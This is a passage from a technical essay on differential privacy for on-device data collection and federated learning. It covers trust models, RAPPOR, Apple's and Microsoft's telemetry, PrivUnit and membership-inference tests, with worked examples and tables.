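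The two models also differ in how long users must trust the company. Local DP requires honest software only at the moment a report leaves the phone. A later breach, sale, warrant or change of chief executive cannot weaken the guarantee for that report, because nobody kept a version without noise. Users must trust a central curator for as long as it holds anything that could reveal the raw updates. With the correlated noise that Google uses, that includes the record of past noise.

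Local differential privacy protects stored data well but offers little protection against a deliberate change of policy. A company can remove the noise in its next app update, and a government can order it to, much as the Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau to do. The change would affect only reports sent afterward.

The operator may also receive the same information without noise by another route. The Supreme Court's opinion notes that Google usually stores users' emails, documents and photographs on its own servers. Noise on keyboard updates does little for the privacy of an email that someone types on Gboard and then sends from a Gmail account. For that user, local DP adds protection only for text that appears nowhere else in the account, such as messages sent through an end-to-end encrypted app, though that may well be the text the user cares about most.

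### Curators with a legal duty

Some institutions do seem to deserve the role of trusted curator. Census offices are the standard example. They collect raw answers from whole populations, and US federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people anonymous in the data it produces (The Census Project, *A Trump push to cut ‘statistical noise’ could mean less data*, 2026). Hospitals are another. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Zhang, Nakada and Zhang, 2024) contrasts smartphone users, who may not fully trust the server, with hospitals that report to a nonprofit organisation or research institute to publish statistics on a disease.

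Their paper also shows how much a trusted institute is worth. They study a simple task, estimating an average of d numbers of which only s differ from zero. There are m machines with n records each, and the server is untrusted, so every machine must protect its own message. The best achievable error then grows in proportion to

s·d / (m·n·ε²).

The total number of records, m·n, has to be much larger than s·d for the estimate to be accurate. A medical study that measures 20,000 genes in 5,000 patients fails this condition even with s = 1. Zhang, Nakada and Zhang conclude that accurate estimates in such problems are possible only with a trusted server. Without a trusted curator, a study of a rare disease could therefore be unable to produce usable statistics.

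The census case also shows that a legal duty to protect data can stay in place while the methods of meeting it change. The June 2026 order removed one method the bureau used to meet its duty of confidentiality and left others, chiefly "coarsening", which means publishing less detailed categories. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, formerly the bureau's chief scientist, said coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the redistricting data, while a department spokesperson said the preference for it would "maintain public confidence in our data". The Census Bureau's page *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now opens with a notice that the bureau is evaluating alternatives that comply with the order. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, reports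 that the bureau has indefinitely delayed a set of survey results for 2025.

The curator was therefore still bound to protect respondents' answers but was no longer free to use differential privacy to do so. People can rely on a statute to make an agency keep raw answers secret, but the amount of noise it adds depends on policy, which a new administration can change in a day.

A phone company's position is weaker than a census office's on both counts. Its promises about training data are mostly its own, made in a privacy policy or a technical paper, and it enforces them with internal access controls. Contracts and outside audits can add some assurance. A company that accepted independent audits of its training servers, with penalties for keeping raw updates, would give users a reason for trust that a privacy policy alone does not. Step 4 treats every large operator alike, which leaves out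 this possibility.

### Trusting some parties and not others

Steps 4 and 5 also assume that people either share one curator or trust nobody. In practice people trust a doctor with some facts, a bank with others and a sister with most of them. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs*, a paper from Google Research, turned this observation into a definition. They draw a graph with a point for each person or organisation and a line between any two that trust each other with their raw data. Write N[v] for person v together with everyone v trusts. A protocol satisfies trust graph DP if, for every v, the combined view of everybody outside N[v] obeys the usual inequality when v's data changes from x to x′:

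Pr[View(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[View(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The view includes all of those outsiders' data and every message they send or receive, so the guarantee holds even if they all pool their information.

The definition reduces to central DP when everyone trusts one central party and nobody else, so that the graph is a star, and to local DP when nobody trusts anybody, so that the graph has no edges. Between these extremes, accuracy depends on the size of the smallest group such that everyone is either in it or trusts someone in it.

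Suppose each of n people holds a number between 0 and Δ, and the group wants the total. The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. Find a group T such that everyone is either in T or trusts someone in T. Mathematicians call this a dominating set.
2. Everyone outside T sends their raw number to a member of T whom they trust.
3. Each member of T adds up the numbers they hold, including their own, adds random noise and publishes the result.
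4. Anyone can add up the published results to estimate the total.

Each party in the set T adds noise with variance 2Δ²/ε², so the mean squared error of the total is at most 2Δ²|T|/ε². The size of T is 1 under central DP, where only the curator adds noise, and n under local DP, where all n people do.

*Differential privacy on trust graphs* (Manurangsi and Wang, 2025) gives an example with five people who each have a number to be summed. Alice and Bob share their locations with each other, as do Bob and Carol, Bob and Dave, Carol and Eve, and Dave and Eve. Bob sends his number to Alice, Carol and Dave send theirs to Eve, and Alice and Eve each publish a noised sum. With Δ = 1 and ε = 1, the error is 4, compared with 2 under central DP and 10 under local DP. Carol, Dave and Eve cannot identify Alice's number even if they pool everything they know.

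Ghazi and colleagues improved on this protocol with secret sharing, in which people split their numbers into random pieces and send one piece to each person they trust. Everyone then publishes a sum of pieces with a little noise added, so that enough noise builds up across each trusted circle. The researchers computed error bounds for nine real networks, six of which appear below. All figures compare mean squared errors at the same ε.

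| Network | Members | Error compared with central DP | Error compared with local DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 10 times | 0.2% |
| Twitter | 81,306 | 961 times | 1.2% |
| Emails at a European institution | 265,214 | 18,074 times | 6.8% |
| Enron emails | 36,692 | 3,061 times | 8.3% |
| Bitcoin (Alpha) trust ratings | 3,783 | 686 times | 18.1% |
| Epinions product reviewers | 75,879 | 15,734 times | 20.7% |

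The gains over local DP are large, but the networks in the table favor the method. The Facebook data came from the friend lists of ten people, so everyone else in the network is connected to at least one of those ten. In the email networks, a line means that two people exchanged messages, not that they would trust each other with raw data. A graph of people who would hand over their typing history would have fewer lines and larger errors. The error is also large compared with central DP in most rows.

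The basic four-step protocol also requires each person to send a raw number to a single contact, who might leak it. Secret sharing helps because each contact holds only a random piece of the number. Ghazi and colleagues also define a robust version, whose privacy guarantee holds even if up to a set number of a person's trusted contacts are dishonest. On most of the four smaller networks where they tested it, the error stayed below 60% of the error under local differential privacy, even when half of each person's contacts were untrustworthy.

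Few keyboard users would want friends to relay their typing, so the method is more plausible with institutions as the trusted intermediaries in the graph. Suppose ten million phone owners live in thirty countries, and each trusts a public body in their own country, but no single body is trusted by all of them. Each public body could add up its own citizens' updates and add noise. The noise in the total would have thirty times the variance it has under central DP, compared with ten million times under local DP. Its standard deviation would be about 5.5 times as large as under central DP, compared with 3,162 times under local DP. Ghazi and colleagues show that the error for sums of vectors, such as model updates, also grows in proportion to |T|, which is thirty here. They mention a similar arrangement in which users of online services choose which other services may see their data.

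The theory takes the graph as given, so a designer can use it to work out how much accuracy is lost under a particular pattern of trust, but not whether that trust is justified. It also treats trust between two people as either present or absent. It does show that step 5 of the argument does not follow from step 4. Even if no single company deserves everyone's trust, that does not mean every phone must hide its data from everyone.

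### The version that survives

Step 4 is too strong. Large holders of data do suffer breaches, receive warrants, change owners and come under orders from above, but their risks differ. A server that deletes updates after four minutes and submits to outside audits is a better curator than a company with a permanent archive and a privacy policy. Some institutions with a legal duty to protect data are trustworthy enough for most purposes, and they may be the only way to get an answer about small populations.

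The argument is sound if narrowed to the claim that no single operator of a global service can expect all its users to trust it with their raw updates indefinitely and with no way to check. The operators' own engineers design their systems on this assumption. Under central DP, any protection those users have against the operator comes from deletion, access controls and law.

Step 5 also fails, because adding noise on the phone is not the only way to avoid relying on a curator. It is the simplest way, and the only one whose guarantee doesn't depend on what happens after the report leaves the phone. Other designs spread the trust over several parties, or let outsiders check the server's code, and lose much less accuracy. An operator that keeps a plain central curator should therefore publish, along with its ε, who can read the raw updates, for how long, and which outsider has verified these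 claims.

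## Local privacy for usage statistics: noise added on the phone

Companies collected statistics with noise added on users' devices before anyone tried this method for training models. Google did this in its Chrome browser in 2014, Apple on iPhones and Macs from 2016, and Microsoft in Windows 10 in 2017. Counting which emoji people type is much easier than training a keyboard model, so these systems are the most favourable test of the local method.

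### One yes-or-no question

All of them build on randomised response, the coin-tossing survey described earlier, which the statistician Stanley Warner devised. Its two coins fix ε at ln 3. In the general version, a phone holds a bit x (1 for yes, 0 for no), sends it unchanged with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

and sends the opposite with probability 1 − p. One probability is exactly e^ε times the other, so the report satisfies ε-local DP. At ε = 1 the phone sends the true answer 73.1% of the time.

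The server then corrects for the false answers. If y is the report, its average value is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x. Solving for x gives the estimate

x̂ = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1),

which is right on average. At ε = 1, each reported yes counts as 1.58 and each no as −0.58. The variance of y is p(1 − p), and dividing y by 2p − 1 divides the variance by (2p − 1)². The variance that each person adds to the total is therefore

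p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)² = e^ε / (e^ε − 1)²,

or about 0.92 at ε = 1.

Suppose three in ten people have a certain habit. Each phone draws a random number between 0 and 1 and truthfully reports whether its owner has the habit if the number is below 0.731.

| Person | Truth | Random number | Report | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.41 | no | −0.58 |
| 2 | yes | 0.13 | yes | 1.58 |
| 3 | no | 0.66 | no | −0.58 |
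| 4 | no | 0.87 | yes | 1.58 |
| 5 | yes | 0.79 | no | −0.58 |
| 6 | no | 0.28 | no | −0.58 |
| 7 | no | 0.05 | no | −0.58 |
| 8 | no | 0.94 | yes | 1.58 |
| 9 | yes | 0.52 | yes | 1.58 |
| 10 | no | 0.37 | no | −0.58 |

The last column adds up to 2.84, which is close to the true count of 3 only by luck. The standard error is √(10 × 0.92), or 3.0, as large as the count itself. If person 5's phone had drawn a lower number, the estimate would have been 5. With a million people, the standard error is about 960, or a tenth of a percentage point.

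For a single yes-or-no answer, no other ε-local method can give the server more information than randomised response at the same ε. This follows from an earlier proof, used in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019), that anyone could produce the other method's output by further processing a randomised-response answer, without knowing the true answer.

### Many possible answers

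Most statistics have more than two possible answers. To extend the method to these, the phone could send its true emoji with some probability and a random other one the rest of the time. With 2,600 emoji and ε = 1, the phone could send the true one only 0.1% of the time, and each person would add a variance of about 880 to the count of a rare emoji.

One-hot encoding works far better. The phone writes a list of 2,600 bits, with a 1 for its own emoji and 0 everywhere else, and flips each bit independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). The exponent is ε/2 because the lists of two people with different emoji differ in exactly two places, so each bit can use half the budget. At ε = 1, the flip probability is 38% and the variance per person drops to 3.9.

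Bebensee's tutorial *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a better-tuned version by Wang's group. Nearly all the bits are zeros, so most of the error comes from zeros flipped to ones. The tuned version flips each 0 less often, with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), but sends the single true 1 correctly only half the time. At ε = 4, this cuts the variance per person from 0.18 to 0.08.

Google's system for Chrome had to count answers that no list contained in advance. Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage without the user's consent, and Google wanted to know which homepages it was installing. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, describe the method:

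1. The browser runs its homepage's domain name through two hash functions, which turn any text into a position between 1 and 128. It writes a 1 at those two positions in a list of 128 bits.
2. It replaces each bit, with probability 75%, by the result of a fair coin toss, and stores the resulting list for good.
3. For each report, it sends a fresh noisy copy of the stored list. It sends a 1 with probability 75% where the stored bit is 1, and with probability 50% where the stored bit is 0.
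4. The server subtracts the ones it expects from noise alone, and looks for the candidate domains that best explain the remaining totals.

Two domains can hash to the same positions, so Google divided the browsers into 32 groups with different hash functions. Domains that collide in one group rarely collide in the others.

About 14 million people who had opted in to usage statistics sent reports daily, each with ε = 0.53. Erlingsson and colleagues expected, at best, to detect domains used by more than 0.1% of respondents, or about 14,000 browsers. They found 31 unexpected homepage domains. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses stood out from the noise, but those accounted for about 85% of all homepages. The method misses rare values. This protects individuals, but a hijacker that had reached only 5,000 browsers would probably have gone unnoticed. Google has since retired RAPPOR.

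### Apple's count mean sketch

A one-hot list covering 250,000 websites would take 250,000 bits per report. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in 2017, describes a shorter encoding called the private count mean sketch. For emoji, Apple used ε = 4, a list of 1,024 positions and 65,536 hash functions. One count proceeds as follows:

1. The phone picks one of the hash functions at random and uses it to turn the emoji into a position, say 31.
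2. It writes +1 at position 31 and −1 at the other 1,023 positions.
3. It flips the sign of each entry with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is 11.9% at ε = 4.
4. It sends the 1,024 signs, which take up 128 bytes, and the number of the hash function.
5. The server keeps a table with a row for each hash function. It rescales each report so that the flips cancel out on average, and adds it to the matching row.
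6. To count an emoji, the server looks up its position in every row, averages the rescaled totals it finds there, and subtracts what other emoji on the same positions would contribute by chance.

A typical report contains about 122 false +1s, and the true +1 remains 88% of the time. If Apple thought a report had a 1% chance of being about a certain emoji, reading the report could raise that estimate to at most 36%.

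With n reports, k hash functions and m positions, the variance of an estimated count is at most roughly

n · [ e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) − 1)² + 1/m + Σf²/(nkm) ],

where f is the true count of each emoji and the sum runs over all of them. The first term comes from the random flips and is the same as for one-hot encoding. The other two come from emoji that share a position. Apple can shrink the last term by adding hash functions, which costs the server more work but adds only a few bits to each report.

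For websites that use too much energy or memory, Apple reduced the report to a single bit. The phone applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads the one mark across all the positions as a pattern of +1s and −1s. It then picks one position at random, flips the sign there with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and sends the resulting sign and its position. At ε = 4, the privacy noise has about six times the variance of the full version.

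New words are harder, because the server has no list of candidates to check. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case English letters alone. Apple's phones send two sketches, one of the whole word at ε = 2 and one of a fragment at ε = 6. The fragment is two letters of the word joined to a small number computed from the whole word. For "Despacito", an example from a shorter Apple article, the fragment might be "sp" with the number 97. The server finds the popular fragments, joins those with the same number into candidate words, and then counts the candidates using the first sketch. Apple found abbreviations such as "wyd" this way, as well as truncated words such as "lov" and "th", which people had typed by accidentally tapping the leftmost suggestion above the keyboard.

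### Published budgets and repeated answers

Microsoft's system measures how long people use each app on Windows. According to Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, the computer sends one bit per app every six hours. If the app was in use for a fraction t of the maximum time, the bit is 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + t · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, the bit is 1 with probability 27% for an app nobody opened, 50% for one used half the time and 73% for one used throughout. Before each report, the computer flips the bit with probability 20%, which strengthens the guarantee. Ding and colleagues give the resulting ε as 0.686, but their formula yields about 0.57 at these settings.

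| System | What it counts | Participants | ε per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Homepage domains | About 14 million | 0.53 |
| Apple | Types of health data in use | Hundreds of millions of devices, across all uses | 2 |
| Apple | Emoji | As above | 4 |
| Apple | Websites with high energy or memory use | As above | 4 |
| Apple | Websites where people want video to play with sound | As above | 8 |
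| Apple | New words | As above | 8 |
| Windows | Time spent in one app | Millions of devices | 0.69 |
| Windows | Time spent in all apps together | Millions of devices | 1.67 |

These figures cover one report, or one round of reports, and a phone may send reports for years. Apple's short overview, *Differential Privacy*, lists daily limits and gives ε = 4 for video with sound, while the technical paper gives 8. A phone that reached every limit in the overview could have a total privacy loss of up to ε = 38 a day across six features. One emoji report a day at ε = 4 adds up to 120 in a month. Bebensee notes that outside researchers had found that an earlier version of the software permitted a loss of up to 16 a day.

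Repeated answers are dangerous because they let the server average away the noise. Suppose someone answers the coin-tossing survey 100 times about a fact that doesn't change, and 75 of the answers are yes. Each yes multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by three, and each no divides them by three, so the 100 answers together raise the odds by a factor of 3^50, or about 7 × 10²³.

Google's remedy, the second step of RAPPOR, was to store the noisy answer and reuse it. The server can learn only this stored answer, no matter how many reports it collects about an unchanged homepage. By the formula of Erlingsson and colleagues, the lifetime privacy budget for that homepage is about 2.04. They warn that the protection weakens when the true value keeps changing predictably, or when one person takes part from several devices or accounts, because each stores its own noisy answer. They add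 that an operator could deliberately exploit this by asking the same users to take part more than once.

App usage changes a little every day, so if a device stored an answer for every possible value, the server would keep receiving new answers. On Windows, each computer picks a random cut-off once, uses it to round its usage up or down to one of a few values, and stores one noisy bit for each value. Small changes in usage then usually leave the report the same.

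Ding and colleagues concede that stored answers break the formal definition of differential privacy. When a stored bit changes, the collector knows that the user's behaviour changed, though not how. The extra 20% chance of flipping each bit makes it harder to tell when the change happened. For each of two apps, more than two million of three million users had the same steady pattern over 31 days, which made them hard to tell apart. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern that at most one other person shared, so the people with the most irregular habits got the least protection.

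Apple limits the number of reports, and the reports carry no device identifier. Apple's server discards the internet address each report arrives with, along with anything that links one report to another, and then shuffles the reports. Apple's product teams see only counts above a threshold. Apple keeps the noised data for up to 18 months.

Unlike the guarantee for a single report, protection over a month of daily reports depends on Apple's server discarding the links between them, and users cannot check that it does. If Apple kept the links, the formal budget of 120 for emoji would guarantee nothing in practice. So even a local system relies on a promise of deletion if it collects data daily, though breaking that promise would expose only noised reports.

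### Apple Intelligence

In April 2025 Apple announced that it was using differential privacy to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. One of these is Genmoji, which draws a new emoji from a written prompt such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple asks randomly chosen phones whether they have seen a fragment of a prompt. A phone may answer truthfully, or it may send a random answer that names another fragment or none. Apple says it sets the noise so that a term can be found only if hundreds of people use it. Only people who have opted in to sharing device analytics take part.

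Emails are too long for this method, so Apple turned the problem into a vote:

1. A language model writes many synthetic emails on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
2. Apple converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones.
3. Each phone computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the nearest synthetic one.
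4. The phone reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns which synthetic emails win most often.
5. Apple uses the winners to train or test its models, or writes variations on them for another round.

This lets Apple avoid collecting noised model updates. The phones choose from a list of existing candidates, a task randomised response handles well. The method can only steer Apple towards topics and styles that the synthetic emails cover, whereas training on the phones could pick up patterns that nobody had thought to include in them.

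MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that Apple planned to extend the approach to Image Playground, Memories Creation, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence in iOS 18.5. In its Apple Intelligence privacy notice of 14 September 2026, Apple writes that it may collect "data about aggregated trends", including about content that Apple Intelligence processes, but doesn't name a method or an ε.

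Apple has not made clear in these announcements whether the system is purely local. The phones add noise themselves, as in the 2017 design, but Apple says it receives only aggregated statistics from the system. That could mean a restricted server at Apple adds up the noisy answers before other teams see the results, as in 2017, or that a separate protocol hides the individual answers from Apple altogether.

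The threshold of hundreds of people doesn't settle the matter either. If each phone gives a yes-or-no answer at ε = 4, a poll of one million phones has a standard error of about 140 people. To stand out by four standard errors, a fragment would need about 550 users, which matches Apple's description. With 100 million phones it would need about 5,500, so Apple would have to use a larger ε or some form of aggregation to find a term with hundreds of users.

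The threshold is how common a term must be before it emerges from the totals, so it also can't replace a published ε. How much Apple could learn from one phone's answer depends on how often that phone answers at random, and Apple's 2025 post gives no figure for this.

### Dishonest phones

Under local DP, users don't have to trust the server. However, its operator has to trust that the phones really added noise, because a made-up report looks like an honest one.

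People can lie about their data in any system. If 1% of clients answer yes when the truth is no, they raise the estimated percentage by one point. The same limit holds under central DP, apart from the curator's noise. Under local DP, the server scales up every report to correct for the random flips, which also scales up the false ones. A phone that skips the random draw and always sends yes counts as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) people in the estimate.

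| ε | Rise in the estimate if 1% of phones always send yes and the truth is no |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 1.02 points |

Stronger privacy lets each dishonest phone distort the estimate more. Cheu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when each phone sends a single report with no further exchange. Under any such protocol, m dishonest phones out of n can shift the estimate by on the order of m/(εn), compared with m/n if they follow the protocol but lie about their data.

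The distortion is worse for statistics with many categories. With one-hot encoding of 2,600 emoji and ε = 4, an honest report contains about 310 ones, nearly all of them noise. A dishonest owner could make a phone send 310 ones for emoji of their choice, and the report would look normal. The server would add 1.16 users to its estimate for each of those emoji, or about 360 in total. If one phone in 360 did this, there would be as many fake users as real ones. At ε = 4, the same phones would have almost no extra influence on a yes-or-no question.

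Better protocols limit this damage. In those that Cheu and colleagues recommend, shared public randomness typically determines which single bit each phone must report, so a dishonest phone has much less to choose. With d categories, the distortion then grows with √d, rather than with d as it does with simple one-hot reports. Cheu and colleagues show that no protocol of this kind can do much better. At ε = 1 and 2,600 categories, roughly 2% of clients could still make the result useless by being dishonest, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

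Dishonest phones are a realistic threat for some statistics. RAPPOR was meant to find software that had hijacked people's browser settings, and such software might also be able to tamper with the browser's reports. A company could also fake many phones to promote its own website or product. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the unmodified code that adds the noise. They also recommend cryptographic protocols that let many phones together imitate a central curator, which can use much less noise and so give each dishonest phone less influence.

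## Training a model on updates noised by each phone

Under local DP, a phone that reports an emoji has to make about 2,600 possible answers hard to tell apart. A phone that sends an update to a keyboard model has to do the same for every possible update, and each update is a list of a million or more numbers. This takes so much noise that researchers have trained large models this way only by accepting a very weak formal guarantee or by protecting less than the phone's full contribution.

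### Noise in every direction

Suppose the model has a million weights and the phone clips its update to length 1. If the change is spread evenly, each weight moves by 0.001. Two updates of length 1 that point in opposite directions are 2 apart. To hide that difference at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the phone must add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 8.4 to every weight, 8,400 times the change in that weight. It can't add less noise to the weights that rarely change, because the guarantee has to cover an owner whose update falls entirely on those weights.

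Bhowmick and colleagues, the Apple team whose work on reconstruction came up earlier, say the difficulty arises because a guarantee of ε roughly limits each phone to sending ε bits of information about its data, however many numbers the update contains. They also point out that local methods gain little from easy problems. Once a model has nearly finished learning, most phones compute short updates, but each phone still has to hide that its own update is short.

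### PrivUnit and ScalarDP

Their method doesn't add noise to each weight. The phone splits its update into a length R and a direction u, which is a vector of length 1, and randomises the two separately. The algorithm for the direction is PrivUnit:

1. Around u, the phone marks off a cap on the sphere of all possible directions. The cap contains every direction v whose inner product with u is at least a threshold γ. The inner product is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
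2. With probability p, the phone picks a random direction V from the cap. Otherwise it picks V from the rest of the sphere.
3. The phone divides V by m, the average inner product of V and u. The result then equals u on average.

With γ = 0 the cap is half the sphere, and PrivUnit is randomised response about which half the update lies in. At ε = 1 the phone picks the correct half 73% of the time. But in a million dimensions, almost every direction in that half is nearly at right angles to u, so m is only about 0.00037 and the phone sends a vector 2,700 times as long as u.

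A larger ε allows a smaller cap, closer to u. Let q be the share of the sphere outside the cap. The phone sends any given direction inside the cap with a probability density proportional to p/(1 − q), and any given direction outside it with a density proportional to (1 − p)/q. Different data would put the cap somewhere else, so PrivUnit satisfies ε-local DP if the ratio of the two densities is at most e^ε:

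p/(1 − p) · q/(1 − q) ≤ e^ε.

In one experiment with 1,068,298 weights, Bhowmick and colleagues gave the direction a budget of 500, with p = 0.993 and a threshold of γ = 0.030. A random direction in so many dimensions typically has an inner product with u of only about 0.001, so fewer than one direction in 10²⁰⁰ falls inside the cap. After rescaling, the phone still sends a vector about 33 times as long as u.

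ScalarDP randomises the length:

1. The phone reduces R to a maximum r_max if it is larger, and divides the range from 0 to r_max into k equal steps.
2. It rounds R at random to one of the two nearest marks, with probabilities that keep the average correct.
3. It reports that mark with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k), and otherwise one of the other marks at random.
4. It rescales the report to correct for the false ones.

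With ε = 10, r_max = 5 and k = 29, the marks are 0.17 apart and the phone reports the chosen mark 99.9% of the time. The length is a single number, so protecting it takes little noise. The phone multiplies the two results to get the noised update, and the total privacy budget is the sum of the two budgets.

For an update of length 1 with d weights, the average squared error of PrivUnit is proportional to d/min(ε, ε²). Halving ε quadruples the error when ε is below 1 but only doubles it when ε is above 1. The error of Gaussian noise is proportional to d·ln(1/δ)/ε² when ε is moderate. The error of Laplace noise, another standard choice, grows with d². The table gives the squared error of one phone's report for a model with a million weights.

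| ε | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁶ | PrivUnit with the best p and γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 million | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 1.2 million | 94,000 |
| 500 | 5,400 | 1,000 |

A more sophisticated algorithm would not reduce the error much. Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* that PrivUnit with the best settings has the smallest possible worst-case error among methods in which each phone sends one ε-private message and the server's estimate is right on average. This holds however the server combines the messages. They add that allowing a small δ makes no significant difference in the local model. Reducing the error further requires a higher ε, more phones or assumptions about the updates.

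### Apple's experiments

Bhowmick and colleagues tested the method in 2018, starting with simulated logistic regression. They fitted a model with 500 weights to 100,000 data points and repeated the experiment 50 times. The trained model did essentially no better than random guessing unless ε was at least about an eighth of the number of weights, or 62.5. Changing the training step size did not help.

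They then trained neural networks on public data divided among simulated users.

| Task | Starting point | Trainable weights | ε tested for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Random weights | 3.3 million | 50 to 500 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random weights | 1.1 million | 100 to 5,000 |
| Classifying Flickr photographs | Model trained on ImageNet, a large image collection | 1.3 million | 50 to 5,000 |
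| Predicting the next word on Reddit | Model trained on Wikipedia | 13.4 million | 100 to 10,000 |

The update's length had a further budget of 10 in each case. The models came close to the accuracy of models trained without privacy only when ε was in the hundreds or thousands, and smaller values could reduce accuracy a lot. These figures cover a single update, so a phone that took part ten times at ε = 500 would have a total budget of 5,000.

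Apple's design adds a central guarantee. The server clips the noised updates, adds its own Gaussian noise and releases only the result. For three of the four tasks, Bhowmick and colleagues put the central ε between 1.76 and 3 at δ = 10⁻⁹. These values assume a population of ten million and more users per round than the experiments simulated, which was at most 200. Only the much weaker local guarantee protects users from the company's own staff.

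Later work reduced the noise by having each phone send less data. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) note in *sqSGD* that most entries of a neural network's gradient are close to zero, so the noise needed to hide all of them can be orders of magnitude larger than the gradient. In their method, each phone sends a random subset of the entries, each rounded to one of a fixed number of levels. This lowers the noise but biases the result. The method trained networks of 0.12 and 1.7 million weights and did better than most alternatives at the same ε. However, they tested it with only ten simulated clients, and they too chose a large ε.

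### The case for a very large ε

An observer who has narrowed a phone's data down to two candidates will, on average, guess wrong at least once in every 1 + e^ε attempts. At ε = 50 that is about once in 5 × 10²¹, which is effectively no protection. Bhowmick and colleagues concede that, read this way, the definition of local differential privacy is "almost vacuous" when ε is much larger than 1.

Their defence is that a curious employee usually has no such pair of candidates. Let p₀ be the probability that the employee could reconstruct the data to some standard without seeing the phone's message. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing it is at most

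e^ε · p₀.

If p₀ is small enough, the product remains tiny even for a large ε. For example, a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels can be treated as a direction in 10,000 dimensions. Someone who doesn't know what it shows has a probability of at most 0.75⁵⁰⁰⁰, or e⁻¹⁴³⁸, of guessing a direction within 60 degrees of the right one. After they see a message with ε = 500, that probability is still at most e⁻⁹³⁸.

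The argument is sound, but the protection depends on how much there is to reconstruct. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has only 1,024 dimensions, and by the same 60-degree standard the bound rules nothing out once ε passes 147. If the secret is one of ten billion equally likely phone numbers, e^ε · p₀ reaches 1 at ε = 23. Beyond these values an attack may still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out its success.

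With PrivUnit, a server that has candidates for the phone's dataset can test them. It knows the current model, so it can compute the update each candidate would produce and take its inner product with the phone's message. In the CIFAR-10 setting with a budget of 100 for the direction, the message almost never falls in the cap around an unrelated update, but it falls in the cap around the true one 73% of the time. In those cases, the server would identify the right candidate and know that it had. Candidates that differ in a single sentence have similar updates and are harder to tell apart.

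The logistic regression experiment shows that the range of ε that allows both learning and protection can be narrow. At ε = 62.5, where the model began to learn, the bound still keeps the probability of a reconstruction within 60 degrees below 0.01%. At ε = 125, it no longer limits that probability. The range is wider for larger models, but the largest values of ε in Apple's tests conflict with the team's own advice for text. The team recommends that a phone take part only if its owner has used at least m different words, and that ε be a small fraction of m. If the goal is to protect single words, ε = 10,000 is too high even for someone who has used all 25,003 words in the model's vocabulary.

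The defence therefore works against a stranger trying to recover a whole photograph or a long typing history, but it is much weaker against a company that already knows its users well and wants to confirm one more fact.

### Protecting one record instead of the whole phone

Many papers on federated learning use "local differential privacy" to mean example-level protection, which covers only a single message or photograph. Suppose a phone clips the gradient of each of 500 messages to the same maximum length and averages them. Changing one message can move the average at most 1/500 as far as changing all of them, so hiding one message takes 1/500 of the noise needed to hide all 500. Less noise is needed only because the guarantee covers less. If a method is ε-private for each message with ε = 1, it guarantees only ε = 500 for all 500 together, which is within the range of Apple's experiments.

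In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested this version of local DP against real attacks. Each client clipped each record's gradient and added noise during training. For comparison, the researchers ran central DP at the level of the whole participant.

One of these attacks was membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Random guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Each of the four participants held an equal share of each dataset, and the attacker was either the server or another participant. The table shows attacks in which the attacker also manipulated the training.

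| Data | Defence | Accuracy of the model | Success of the server's attack | Success of a participant's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Photographs | Local, ε = 8.6 | 68% | 53% | 55% |
| Photographs | Central, ε = 5.8 | 69% | Not tested | 52% |
| Shopping records | None | 84% | 82% | 68% |
| Shopping records | Local, ε = 8.6 | 65% | 62% | 54% |
| Shopping records | Central, ε = 5.8 | 70% | Not tested | 55% |
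| Hospital discharges | None | 56% | 71% | 66% |
| Hospital discharges | Local, ε = 8.6 | 48% | 59% | 58% |
| Hospital discharges | Central, ε = 5.8 | 45% | Not tested | 52% |

Naseri and colleagues did not test the server's attack under central DP, because that model assumes an honest server. A guarantee of ε = 8.6 would allow an attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time, so these attacks were far less accurate than the guarantee permits. This supports the view that a moderately large ε can be useful in practice, though a better attack might come closer to the limit.

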